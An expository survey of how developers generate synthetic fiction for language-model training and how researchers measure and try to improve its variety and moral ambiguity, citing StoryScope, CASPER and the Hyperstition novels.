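# Making model-written stories more varied and morally complex for use as training data

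## Why models are trained on model-written stories, and how the stories are made

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. People wrote most of that text, but developers now add synthetic data, which is text written by other language models. Some of this data is fiction, including children's tales in simple vocabulary, short moral fables, and stories in which an AI assistant behaves well under pressure. These stories tend to resemble one another, spell out their lessons, and resolve their conflicts neatly. Researchers have tried many ways to reduce these tendencies.

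Two models take part. The generator writes the stories. The trained model is the one whose weights a developer then adjusts on those stories; it may be an unrelated system or a later version of the generator itself. Training means something quite narrow here. The software goes through a story one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each position the trained model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then shifts the weights so that the token the generator actually wrote becomes more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers shape language models, gives the quantity that this kind of training minimises:

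−Σⱼ log p(uⱼ | s, u₁, …, uⱼ₋₁)

Here s is the prompt, u₁, u₂ and so on are the tokens of the text that the first model wrote, and p is the probability under the model in training. Every token has the same weight in the sum, whether it belongs to a closing moral or a remark about the weather. If nine thousand stories out of ten thousand end in a reconciliation, the training makes reconciliation the probable ending. Homogeneity is similarity among many stories, as distinct from the quality of any one, so a reader of a single story would never notice this fault, but the trained model learns it in full.

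### Why developers want such stories

The plainest reason to train on model-written stories is volume. *Special Persona Training Hyperstition Progress Report 2* describes a corpus of forty thousand stories, each about ten thousand words long, about angel-like beings who help humanity. The same project had already produced five thousand novels, which Aaron Silverbook's *Silicon Morality Plays* offered to AI laboratories for experiments. The cost was small by publishing standards, though not trivial. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook told a funder that $5,000 covered only part of the cost of roughly a billion tokens. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) gives a firmer figure. It reports spending $4,400 to generate 51,336 stories of around 5,000 words for comparison with human ones, and to analyze each story in detail, which comes to less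 than nine cents per story.

Human fiction can also be expensive to acquire. The literary scholar Elkins argues in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (2026) that AI companies depend on modern novels and have taken large legal risks to get them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, settled a case over pirated books for $1.5 billion. The court in that case treated training on lawfully acquired books as fair use, so the settlement was over how Anthropic got its copies. A developer who generates stories avoids the question of how the books were acquired.

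Generating stories with a model also lets researchers control their language, vocabulary and content. *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) supplies children's stories in seventeen languages of India, with a restricted vocabulary, for training very small models that would learn poorly from ordinary web text. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026) does something similar with moral microfiction in Romanian, which has few compact models. Experimenters need this control even more. *Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of how fictional characters influence an AI assistant, required thousands of stories about helpful people who start talking about bees whenever someone tells them not to do something, and no existing collection has that many.

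The last reason for training models on stories is to shape how they behave. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that a story can show an action together with the reasons for it, because a narrator can follow a character's deliberation and state of mind. A chat transcript has less room for this because its turns are fixed. According to *Aligned AI Role-Model Fiction*, an Alignment Forum topic page created by Roger Dearnaley, any role model for advanced AI has to be fictional because advanced AI that reliably behaves well does not exist yet. Anthropic has trained Claude models on such stories. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that mixing documents about well-behaved AI systems into early training made a model choose harmful actions less often.

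This last purpose is hard to reconcile with moral complexity, because a story written to demonstrate a principle has to show that the principle is right. Each story in the angel corpus is built around three principles from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. "No Racism" and "Minimize existential risk" caused trouble because the obvious antagonists were a very racist man and a character called Doctor Apocalypse.

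### The stages of training

Stories can enter a model's training at several points. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for one fully open family of models.

A base model is the result of the first and longest stages of training, in which a model learns only to continue text. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtrained on 100 billion tokens selected more carefully, then trained briefly on long documents. In Lambert's example, a base model completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with George W. Bush's name, then continues with fragments of web pages.

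Post-training comes next and turns the base model into an assistant. Given the same words about the president, a post-trained model names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first in post-training. It applies the next-token method described above to requests paired with good answers. The model picks up the format of an answer and the basic ability to follow instructions.

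In preference tuning, a person or a model marks the better of two answers to the same request, and training raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. Some methods first use many such comparisons to train a separate reward model, which gives each answer a single score.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The scoring system can check whether a sum or a piece of code is correct. Stories have no comparable check, so anyone who applies reinforcement learning to fiction has to build another way to score them.

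An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares texts against written criteria. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a model comparison less than a cent. At those prices, a developer with forty thousand stories to sort will rarely use human judges.

Tice and colleagues put their documents into pretraining and midtraining, where they made up about one per cent of the tokens. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model with synthetic document fine-tuning (further training on generated texts that resemble ordinary documents instead of chats), then with supervised fine-tuning. Elkins suspects that the generator's own post-training is partly to blame for flat fiction because it rewards caution and literal obedience, and recalls livelier results from the older models GPT-2 and GPT-3. This remains an informed guess because those early experiments also used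 different settings and custom training on single authors.

### From premise to training set

A basic pipeline has five stages: premise, prompt, draft, filter and training set. One small experiment in *Story Imprinting* uses all five to test whether a trained model would pick up a character's unspoken dislike of spreadsheets.

In the premise, one person needs another's help, either with a spreadsheet or with something painful such as a bereavement. The researchers prompted one model to write only the dialogue, then gave that dialogue to another model and prompted it to add narration hinting at the helper's feelings through posture and metaphor. This let them vary the narration while keeping the dialogue fixed. In the resulting draft, the helper gives sound advice on named ranges while her fingers hesitate over the keys.

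Two LLM judges read each draft, and the researchers discarded it if either judge found that the narration stated the preference openly. This left three training sets of 4,000 stories each: one in which the helper likes spreadsheets, one in which it dislikes them, and one in which it shows no attitude. Each story became one supervised fine-tuning example, in which a user asks for a story without mentioning the trait and the assistant replies with the story. The researchers computed the training signal only on the reply.

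Kutasov and colleagues describe a larger version, designed to keep quality high without losing diversity. Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts or podcast transcripts, and splits them into several thousand subtypes. It then drafts several documents within each subtype in one session, so that later drafts can differ from earlier ones. A fresh copy of the model reviews and rewrites each draft. A final scoring step filters out documents that conflict with Anthropic's constitution. The drafting prompt also bans certain names, including Chen, Sarah and Emily, which suggests that the model overuses them by default.

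The methods that researchers have proposed against sameness and neatness act at four places in this sequence.

| Where the method acts | Methods | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Human plots and passages; personas, viewpoints and story attributes | The generator's habits of telling |
| The draft | Critique and revision; drafting by several agents | Usually the premise |
| The choice among drafts | Sampling many drafts and selecting for variety | The drafts themselves |
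| The generator's weights | Training on human fiction; training with an explicit reward for variety | The premise and the prompt, unless the developer changes them too |

Changing the prompt is the easiest option and by far the most common. This usually means adding a seed, which is material that makes one story differ from the next. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a research competition on judging whether two stories are alike, found its first generated stories repetitive, so it began inserting topics such as "love triangle" into the prompt and used many commercial models to write the stories. The angel corpus went further and varied the historical setting, the literary form and the angel's role, then added random words and a stock plot device from the website TV Tropes. For the earlier novels, Silverbook borrowed whole plots from existing books, because the models tended to run on and their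 stories became too similar without a plot to follow.

A seed changes what the generator writes about but may do little to change how it tells the story. Selection is more limited, because a filter can only choose from stories that have already been written. Changing the generator's weights has the deepest effect, but it requires access to them and a separate training run.

### A night nurse, told flatly

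The differences are easier to see with an invented premise, in which a night nurse finds that a colleague falsified a record to protect a patient. The premise leaves open what the colleague changed and what would have happened to the patient without the change.

The following summary illustrates the sort of story a generator tends to write from this premise. Sarah notices that a blood pressure reading in the chart does not match the monitor, and her chest tightens. In the break room, her colleague Emily admits that she entered a worse figure so that the hospital would not discharge an old man with nowhere to go. They talk until dawn, then go to the supervisor, who thanks them for their honesty and finds the old man a place in a hostel. As the sun comes up, Sarah understands that kindness and truth were never opposed.

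The illustration follows tendencies that Russell and colleagues found when they compared model-written stories with human ones: a narrator who states the lesson, a single plotline, an ending in acceptance, fear described as a bodily sensation, and fewer morally ambivalent protagonists. The premise could have posed a real dilemma. A doctor on the next shift might treat the old man for a condition he does not have, and somebody sicker may be waiting for the bed. But without the bed, he would be on the street in January. The hostel place resolves all of this without anyone having to give anything up.

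### Quality, variety and moral depth

The nurse story may have three separate problems, which concern quality, variety and moral depth. Quality is whether a story's prose is good, its events fit together and a reader wants to go on. Variety is a property of a collection, so it can't be assessed from a single story. Moral depth, like quality, is a property of one story, and means how much of a moral problem the story takes in, including the reasons against its hero's choice. An important part of moral depth is moral ambiguity, which leaves a reader with good reasons for more than one judgement of a character, choice or outcome. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) tests the ethical reasoning of AI systems with published fiction, because the dilemmas there have no correct answer built in. It counts tolerance for irresolution among the marks of mature moral thinking, along with attention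 to context and to specifics. These are criteria for reasoning, but they also apply reasonably well to stories.

Each of the three can rise while another falls. If an editing step rewrites a thousand nurse stories towards whatever version a judge likes best, every story improves but the stories become more alike. If each prompt instead gets a random plot twist, the collection becomes more varied, but the stories in which the colleague turns out to be poisoning patients lose their dilemma, because the nurse clearly should report a poisoner. If the prompt requires every story to stop before the nurse decides whether to report the colleague, each one may be ambiguous, but they all end the same way. Adding more argument on both sides could deepen a story but also make it tedious to read.

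Readers called the stories in the angel corpus "surprisingly readable", but according to the project's report they were far too repetitive for human enjoyment. The report adds that they may not have been repetitive enough for training, because blunt, repeated statements that the angels are always good seemed to work better on the trained model than the fiction did. Kutasov and colleagues reached nearly the opposite view from their own experiments and call diversity of data crucial. The disagreement is still open, because the two groups trained different models on different material and the angel project's team described its own result as tentative.

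## How flatness and moral ambiguity are measured

Settling such a disagreement requires a way to measure how repetitive a collection of stories is. Early comparisons relied on reading the stories. *Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) compared 250 stories that crowdworkers in the United States wrote in 2019 with 80 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in March 2023. All the stories continued the same premise, in which a person creates an artificial human and the creator or another person falls in love with it. The crowdworkers wrote about grief, loneliness and war with robots, and one had two perfect androids abandon their inventors for each other. The models' stories, especially those from GPT-3.5, hardly differed from one another. They tended to open with "Once upon a time", put a brilliant scientist in a made-up city, and end with a moral such as "love knows no boundaries".

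The models' stories had more varied characters than the crowdworkers' stories, but less varied plots. A quarter of GPT-4's stories had a same-sex couple, compared with 7 per cent of the human ones. The inventor was a woman in 25 per cent of the two models' stories combined, compared with 10 per cent of the crowdworkers'. A single score for variety would have hidden one of these differences, so anyone measuring variety first has to decide what should vary.

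### Four measures of variety

The cheapest measures count words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and distinct-n is the share of a collection's n-grams that differ from one another:

distinct-n = (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

Distinct-2 is the number of different pairs of neighbouring words divided by the total number of pairs. "The nurse saw the chart and the nurse saw the monitor" contains ten pairs, seven of them different, so its distinct-2 is 0.7. The score falls as a collection grows because common pairs recur, so only collections of equal length can be compared fairly. A more serious problem is that distinct-n doesn't measure variety in plot. A generator could tell the night nurse story twice, once with Sarah and a blood pressure reading and once with Tomasz and an oxygen level, and still score well.

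Other word-based measures count the n-grams in a text that do not appear in a large body of existing text. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) point out in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* that these measures have produced contradictory results. Lu and colleagues found that professional authors scored 66 per cent higher than language models, while Padmakumar and colleagues, using a similar measure, found that post-training raised models above the average human. Later work also found that such scores do not match the judgements of expert readers.

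A second approach compares meanings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For N stories with embeddings v₁ to v_N, the mean pairwise distance is

D = [2 / N(N − 1)] Σᵢ<ⱼ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ))

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, so D is 0 for a collection of identical stories. Because D is an average, very different collections can have the same score. Suppose ten stories retell two plots, five times each, and the two plots lie 0.9 apart. Of the 45 pairs, 25 are 0.9 apart and the other 20 are 0 apart, so D is 0.5. Ten stories that each lie 0.5 from all the others also have a D of 0.5, although the two collections are clearly not equally varied. An embedding also mixes everything about a text, so moving the nurse to a space station may change it more than changing her decision does.

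Entropy handles the repeated plots better. If pₖ is the share of stories that have plot k, then

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

and the effective number of plots is e raised to the power H. Take ten stories, eight with one plot and two with plots of their own. The shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, H comes to about 0.64, and the effective number is about 1.9. A plain count would report three plots, but the collection offers roughly the variety of one that divides evenly between two. With ten different plots the effective number would be ten.

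The weakness of the effective number is that somebody has to decide when two stories have the same plot. If the nurse stories are sorted by ward and type of record, there may be hundreds of plots, but if they are sorted by what happens, "a colleague confesses and everyone forgives her" may cover nearly all of them. Elkins cites an analysis by Rettberg and Wigers of 11,800 model-written stories about different countries. Most followed one pattern, in which a hero who lives in a small town, or has just returned to one, settles a minor dispute by rediscovering local traditions and organising events for the neighbours. With plots described that broadly, the effective number is not far above one, but a finer description would give a larger number for the same stories.

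All of these describe a collection. Rarity by nearest neighbours describes one story x, by its average distance to the k stories most like it:

r(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ ‖x − xⱼ‖, with the sum over the k nearest stories

A developer could use this to keep the rare stories and drop the rest. But a story that breaks off halfway, or is inconsistent about who its hero is, will also have few close neighbours. Rarity also depends on the collection, so a story that is rare in one may be ordinary in another.

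### StoryScope

Russell and colleagues' StoryScope project applies this last measure to narrative choices instead of wording. The researchers took 10,272 short stories from anthologies in Books3, a collection of pirated books, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash infer a prompt of up to 120 words that could have produced each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then each wrote a story for every prompt, apart from 24 refusals. With the human originals, this makes 61,608 stories. Because the human and model stories are matched by prompt, a difference between authors is unlikely to be just a difference in subject.

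To find out what to measure, the researchers set aside 600 stories from 100 other prompts. GPT-5.1 summarized each story under ten headings from narrative theory, including plot, time, revelation and perspective. It then compared the summaries of the six versions of each premise, noted where the authors differed, and proposed multiple-choice questions about those differences. Three rounds produced 408 questions, and merging near-duplicates left 304. One question is how often the narrative jumps across time, and another is whether the protagonist's own choices bring about the ending. When the researchers had GPT-5.1 compare the raw texts instead of the summaries, it proposed mainly questions about style.

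Gemini 3 Flash then read every story in full and answered all 304 questions about it. The answers are the story's features, and they represent it as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Because GPT-5.1 was looking for differences, the list favours questions on which human and model fiction differ. This makes it useful for finding differences but unreliable for measuring how similar the two kinds of fiction are overall.

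The gaps were large. The researchers removed the 47 features that depend on style and trained a classifier on the remaining 257. It separated human-written from model-written stories with a macro-F1 of 93.2 per cent. This score averages performance on the two classes and counts both misses and false alarms against the classifier. A classifier using only 30 core features scored 84.8 per cent. The result held when the researchers matched the stories for length, and it barely changed when they edited the model-written stories to remove clichés.

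The variety results use distances in the same space, with k set to 25. When all the stories are ranked from most common to rarest, the average human story is at the 71st percentile and the average model-written one is at the 49th. The human version was the rarest of the six for 58 per cent of prompts, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance. Among the rarest 1 per cent of the test stories, 42 were human and 41 came from models, but the models had written five times as many stories overall, so they produced stories this rare at a much lower rate.

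Part of the human lead probably arises because five in six stories in the pool are model-written, which gives a story that resembles model fiction far more potential neighbours. A comparison within each group avoids this problem, and human stories are still more spread out. They lie about a fifth farther from their own centre than model-written stories do from theirs (33.2 units against 27.4). The centres of any two models are 4.3 units apart on average, and a model's centre is 6.6 units from the human one. Both distances are small compared with the roughly 30 units between a typical story and the centre of its group. No single feature identifies a story as model-written, so the classifier needs many of them together.

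The five models also differ from one another. A classifier correctly identified which of the six sources a story came from 68 per cent of the time, and most of its mistakes confused one model with another. Events escalate least in Claude's stories. GPT-5.4 often uses gossip to move a plot and tends to leave reconciliations partial. Gemini's stories have the tidiest endings but also the bleakest settings, with 88 per cent set in places labelled oppressive, so a bleak setting evidently does little to prevent a neat ending. Using several models would add some variety to a training set, but the five models' stories are all more like one another than like the human stories.

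### Asking which two stories are alike

Instead of using a list of features, Thennal D K and Hatzel showed a judge a reference story and two candidates, and asked which candidate's narrative was closer to the reference's. People find this comparison easier than scoring a story for creativity. The stories were written for 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, with two human stories and two from each of ten models for every prompt. The human stories were 200 to 300 words long and had at least 100 upvotes. The two for each prompt were posted within fifteen minutes of each other, which left little time for one author to react to the other.

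For each of 100 such triplets, two people, one in India and one in Nigeria, chose the candidate story closer to the reference, and they agreed on 86 per cent. When the reference came from a model and the candidates were a human story and one from a different model, they chose the model's story 91 per cent of the time. When the model's story came from the same model as the reference, they chose it every time. Even when the reference was a human story and the candidates were another human story and a model's story on the same prompt, they chose the model's story in 73 per cent of cases, though only eleven triplets were of this kind.

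To extend the comparison, the researchers used an automatic judge. GPT-5 broke each story into abstract themes, actions and outcomes, and a second model computed embeddings of these descriptions, which keeps names and scenery from dominating the comparison. The method agreed with the human judges 82 per cent of the time, and the researchers ran it on all 53,240 triplets in their scheme. For most of the larger models, when one of a model's stories was the reference, the judge rated that model's other story as closer to it than a rival candidate between 80 and 90 per cent of the time. For human authors the figure was 31 per cent, well below the 50 per cent that random choice would give.

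Simple geometry explains how a figure can fall below chance. Suppose the human stories for a prompt scatter independently around some typical treatment. The average squared distance between two of them is then twice the average squared distance from one of them to the typical treatment. A model that always writes the typical treatment will therefore be closer to most human stories than those stories are to each other. Thennal D K and Hatzel describe the leading models as converging on a "mean" narrative. The small OLMo models, by contrast, wrote stories that differed from human ones but still resembled each other. Asking a model to depart from all the earlier stories did little to help.

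This is why a generator's stories can each compare well with human work and still make a poor training set together. The study is limited evidence about training sets, however, because its stories are very short and it compares only stories written from the same prompt. Its results therefore apply to a developer who runs one premise many times, and much less to a corpus in which every story starts from a different premise.

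*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that model-written stories tend to be uniformly positive and calm, and that readers find human endings more surprising and like them better. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) mapped relationships between characters in science fiction and found that models favour dense networks of friendly relationships, while human authors give hostile relationships more structure. Such findings depend on the model and the prompts, as Gemini's bleak settings show.

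### The parts of moral ambiguity

None of these measures shows whether a story is morally ambiguous. Ambiguity depends on which judgements a reader could reasonably reach, so no program can count it directly, but a person or a model can check parts of it.

| Part | What it could look like in the night nurse story | Do StoryScope or CASPER give figures? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent protagonist | The nurse covers for her colleague, and the story gives reasons to admire her and reasons to blame her | Yes |
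| Open ending | The story stops before anyone learns whether the false reading did harm | Yes |
| Unstated lesson | No line announces that kindness and truth were never opposed | Yes |
| Unreliable narrator | The nurse tells the story and leaves out that she wants her colleague's job | No |
| Competing goods | The bed can go to the old man or to a sicker patient, and both need it | No |

StoryScope comes closest to measuring ambivalence directly. One of its questions is whether a story frames its protagonist's choices as clearly positive, clearly negative or mixed. The framing was mixed in 59 per cent of human stories and 38 per cent of model-written ones, even though the model-written stories gave more weight to moral and philosophical questions (3.7 against 3.3 on a five-point scale) and more often used dialogue for philosophical debate (59 per cent of stories against 34 per cent). Length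 may explain some of the difference in ambivalence, because three of the five models wrote only about 3,000 words where the prompts asked for about 6,200 on average, and a short story has less room for mixed motives. The researchers checked the effect of length on their classifier, but not on this percentage.

For open endings the best evidence comes from Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER in the Machine*. CASPER is a method for classifying how a story portrays its protagonist. It uses eight pairs of opposites from the literary scholar Baruch Hochman:

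- stylised or natural
- coherent or incoherent
- whole or fragmentary
- literal or symbolic
- complex or simple
- transparent or opaque
- changing or static
- closed or open

A character is closed if the story ends with every question about them settled. The researchers collected 200 stories from another Reddit forum, had a model infer a prompt from each, and generated 4,400 more stories with eight models. The eight models were older and mostly small, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama 3.

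On seven of the eight pairs, most human protagonists and most model-written ones fell on the same side. They differed on closure, as most human stories left something about the protagonist unresolved and most model-written stories did not. Models also wrote more protagonists who change during the story, more who follow a stock type and more who stand for an idea, as one would expect of stories built to deliver a lesson. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Genre had some effect, and only 59 per cent of protagonists in the models' science fiction and fantasy had closed endings. Closure also varied a great deal between runs, with only 3 per cent of prompts giving the same label every time, so a neat ending does not seem to follow from the premise.

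An open ending alone is weak evidence of moral ambiguity. A story that stops before the heroine learns whether she got the job may pose no moral question. A story can also resolve its whole plot and still be morally ambiguous. For example, readers may disagree about whether a nurse was right to report her colleague, even after learning what happened to everyone involved.

StoryScope measures how openly stories state their lessons in two ways. The narrator comments on the theme, beyond anything the characters think, in 77 per cent of model-written stories, but also in 52 per cent of the published human ones. On a five-point scale of how explicitly a story spells out its morals, models average 3.9 and human authors 3.3. The study's design may exaggerate the gap slightly, because the prompts could lead models to repeat a lesson they had just been given. Gemini wrote the prompts and was instructed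 to convey each story's theme in them. One sample prompt says that events will alter the heroine's perspective on the living and the dead.

Another way to measure a story's lesson is to ask readers what it is. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) treats the moral of a story as open to interpretation, and tests whether language models reproduce the variation in the morals that people draw. Nobody seems to have used that variation to score generated stories, but it would suit the definition of moral ambiguity well. If twenty readers of a nurse story all write down the same moral, the story is not ambiguous, even if its narrator never states that moral. If they disagree, someone still has to check their reasons, because readers will also disagree about a muddled story.

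The remaining two parts, unreliable narration and competing goods, lack comparable figures. Researchers have tried to detect unreliable narrators automatically, as in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025), but neither CASPER's categories nor StoryScope's core features include reliability. CASPER's opaque characters, whose thoughts stay hidden, are at most loosely related. For competing goods, *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) provides a usable specification. It has a model turn film synopses into dilemmas between two defensible choices, each with real moral weight, and tells it to invent opposing values if the synopsis has none. A judge could use the same wording to test stories, though it is not known how often model-written fiction would pass.

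The published results also don't show how often the parts occur together, which matters more than how often any one of them occurs. If ambivalent protagonists and silent narrators occurred independently, about 28 per cent of human stories and 9 per cent of model-written ones would have both. They are probably not independent, so these figures are only rough guesses. Russell and colleagues have released the features of every model-written story, so anyone could count the real overlap in those stories.

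### How far to trust a model's labels

Nearly all of these figures rely on labels that a language model assigned. For StoryScope, Gemini 3 Flash gave consistent answers across five separate runs, with an agreement of 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. To check whether the answers were also correct, two people answered 240 of the questions, spread over 12 stories. Their agreement with Gemini averaged 0.84, and their agreement with each other was 0.74.

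Those agreement figures are good, but they pool all the questions. With 12 stories and about 20 questions on each, no feature can have been checked more than 12 times, and many of the 304 were not checked at all. The ambivalence label has no agreement figure of its own, although careful readers differ on whether a story endorses its hero far more than on where it is set.

Random mistakes would make the gap between 59 and 38 per cent look smaller than it is, but a systematic mistake could make it look larger. Human authors state their judgements less often, and Gemini may have answered "mixed" for some stories that imply a clear judgement. The ambivalence figure would then partly repeat the measure of whether stories state their lesson. Researchers could test this with a small study in which several people read a few hundred stories and answer only the question about ambivalence.

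CASPER's labels are less reliable. Trained annotators labelled 100 stories for Brei and colleagues, with moderate overall agreement (0.56). Measured against the final human labels, the automatic labels had a macro-F1 of 84 per cent for whether a character changes and 75 for closure, but only 57 for whether a character seems whole. Scores also depended on the model. With the same prompts, Llama 3.3 70B scored 75 on closure and GPT-4o-mini scored 39. Llama still missed many closed endings, finding them in 25 per cent of the test stories, while the annotators found them in 41 per cent. The finding that models favour closed endings therefore rests on one of the better labels, though the exact size of the difference is uncertain. The finding that human and model-written characters are equally whole deserves little weight.

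Narrow questions about a story are more trustworthy than broad scores for its quality. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) measures tension by how hard it is for a model to predict a story's ending as the story unfolds. The endings of stories from *The New Yorker* were hard to predict, while stories by the leading language models had the lowest tension of any collection in the study. Yet LLM judges using ordinary scoring rubrics rated the models' stories above professional human fiction. A developer who filtered stories with such a judge could be selecting for the predictability they want to remove.

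The human stories in a comparison need the same scrutiny, because the gap between models and humans may depend on which humans are chosen. StoryScope took its human stories from books, CASPER took them from Reddit, and Beguš collected them from crowdworkers, eleven of whom copied some of their material from the web.

### Why the fiction comes out flat

Language models tend to write flat, morally simple stories, even though developers have trained them on tens of thousands of novels, many of them full of liars, bad choices and unresolved endings. Elkins calls this a paradox and looks for the cause partly in how the models work.

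Elkins's central idea is narrative causation, in which a plot event surprises the reader when it happens but seems inevitable afterwards. Elizabeth Bennet's marriage to Darcy seems unthinkable at the start of *Pride and Prejudice* but natural by the end. A language model writes forwards, one token at a time, and favours what is likely given the text so far, so it has no built-in way to start from the ending and prepare for it. Elkins adds that fiction keeps changing the importance of its details. For example, a dinner guest may be a background detail until someone is found dead. A novel's emotional effect is also difficult to produce because word choice, sentence rhythm, scenes and the arc of the whole book must all build towards the same moments.

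Elkins's argument describes good plots well but doesn't fully explain flat ones. Current models compute fresh weights over all the preceding text for every new token, so a dinner guest mentioned early on can become important in chapter ten, contrary to Elkins's claim that a model cannot go back and give an early detail more weight. A generator can also work around the limits of writing forwards by outlining the ending first, or by writing several versions and choosing among them. Elkins suggests something similar, with a person in the loop. The benchmark results that Elkins cites come from reading comprehension tests on earlier models. The argument also concerns surprise and suspense more than morals, and it doesn't explain why a narrator would announce that honesty is best, since writing one token at a time doesn't require that.

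Assistant training is a better candidate for that habit. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) argue that training an assistant to be honest, direct and helpful trains out behaviour that fiction depends on, such as writing convincing lies, letting a narrator mislead the reader, and leaving people to work things out for themselves. On their account, a good assistant's habits become faults in a story, where characters explain their motives and conflicts get resolved too directly. Zierstek and colleagues work for a company that builds fiction models, and they offer this argument as a reason for their approach but did not test it separately.

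*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) had language models play villains and found that they did worst with manipulative characters and with traits such as deception and selfishness. They did better with villains driven by arrogance or ambition. If models were simply bad at playing unpleasant people, they should have struggled as much with arrogance as with deceit. The pattern fits a conflict between deceitful roles and training in honesty and helpfulness. Such a conflict would also explain how Gemini can write bleak settings with tidy endings, since a bleak setting doesn't require the model to deceive anyone. This evidence is indirect, because playing a liar in conversation is a different task from writing a story about one without judging them.

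Another explanation is that the people who rate answers for preference tuning tend to prefer text that feels familiar, so training moves the model towards the most familiar version of any story. Zhang and colleagues have argued that raters have this bias, and Hamilton and Mimno traced the recurring names, settings and professions in model-written stories to preference data rather than to the original training text. This explains sameness more easily than it explains moralising, although a neat moral is also familiar. LLM judges that favour predictable stories would have the same effect.

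These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different remedies. Developers would need planning or new kinds of model to address a problem caused by the architecture, whereas they could address one caused by training by changing the training or writing prompts that work against it. The evidence leans towards training, since *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that one model's stories lost variation during post-training, while its architecture stayed the same.

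## Human plots and passages as seeds in the prompt

If a generator gets its habits from post-training, the easiest remedy is to put some human writing in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Developers do this in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of the human text ends up in the story.

| Seed | What enters the prompt | What the generator keeps | What it writes over |
|---|---|---|---|
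| Borrowed plot | A summary of an existing story, often beat by beat | The order of events | Names, places, voice and wording |
| Example passage | A story or page, with a request for something similar | Length, format and some of the style | Events and characters |
| Random draw of examples | A few examples, picked afresh for each call from a larger pool | The pattern the examples share | The particulars of each example |
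| Compulsory fragments | Many human paragraphs, which must make up most of the story | The sentences themselves | The context each paragraph came from |

*SemEval-2026 Task 4* used a simple form of plot borrowing. To get pairs of similar stories, it had models retell a plot with the same sequence of events but new names, places and details. That suits a competition about similarity, but a training set made by retelling one plot a hundred times would have an effective number of plots close to one. Variety from this method requires nearly as many plots as stories. A bare premise can't replace a full plot, because it leaves the middle and the end to the generator. The model-written stories that Thennal D K and Hatzel compared were much alike even though people had written their premises.

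An example passage can set a story's form while leaving the plot to the generator. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025), a study of variety in training data, gives the generator a sample story and a topic of at most three words, then asks for five short sentences on the topic in a style like the sample's.

### The making of the Hyperstition novels

The Hyperstition project, named after a term for fictions that help make themselves true, borrowed the plots of its 5,000 novels from existing stories. For roughly the first 2,000, Aaron Silverbook asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT to summarise popular public-domain fiction beat by beat, with a marked beginning, middle and end. This worked, but the models were easily confused, so the rest of the plots came from WikiPlots, a collection of plot summaries from Wikipedia. For novelty, Silverbook added three random plot devices from TV Tropes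 to each prompt, which the models worked into the plot.

According to Silverbook, the models ran on when they had no borrowed plot because they don't keep track of which questions a long story has raised and answered, or of how tense it is. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten sent in about two hundred plot ideas. Some were good, but most didn't spell out enough of the beats for a model to follow. A useful plot seed therefore seems to need more detail than a clever two-sentence idea provides.

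The makers judged the prose harshly. In a report on the first 500 novels, Silverbook wrote that to a human reader they "still kinda suck". The models dropped plot threads, mixed up characters' names and repeated the image of words hanging between people a dozen times in one book. By then the team was using pages of writing advice, samples of its own fiction, editing passes and several models per book, and rated the result half-decent. When all 5,000 were finished, Silverbook called some models' novels "nearly enjoyable to read". These are impressions, and the reports contain no measurements of variety or quality. Silverbook also doubted that readability mattered much if the readers were going to be language models, which the training experiments would have to test.

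In 2026 the team ran a contest for better AI fiction. *Machining Friction*, an essay by one of the semi-finalists, quotes the team's warning against entering a system that pastes in a Hemingway story and moves it to Mars. This is roughly plot borrowing, which the team had found good enough for a training corpus but evidently didn't think solved the problem of writing good fiction.

Nor did adding more kinds of seed solve the problem of repetition, as *Special Persona Training* reported of the later angel corpus.

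### Huckleberry Finn with a good companion

Silverbook's example of a borrowed plot is *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, retold with a helpful AI companion who stays supportive throughout. The novel is a hard case for the method because only part of its moral difficulty comes from the plot.

Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Everyone who raised Huck taught him that helping Jim is theft, and he believes it. He writes a letter telling Jim's owner where to find him and feels washed clean of sin. Then he thinks about Jim for a while and tears the letter up, expecting to go to hell for it. Few readers now doubt that he does the right thing, but they can still disagree about how much credit he deserves for doing what he thinks is wrong, and about how much he has understood about slavery by the end.

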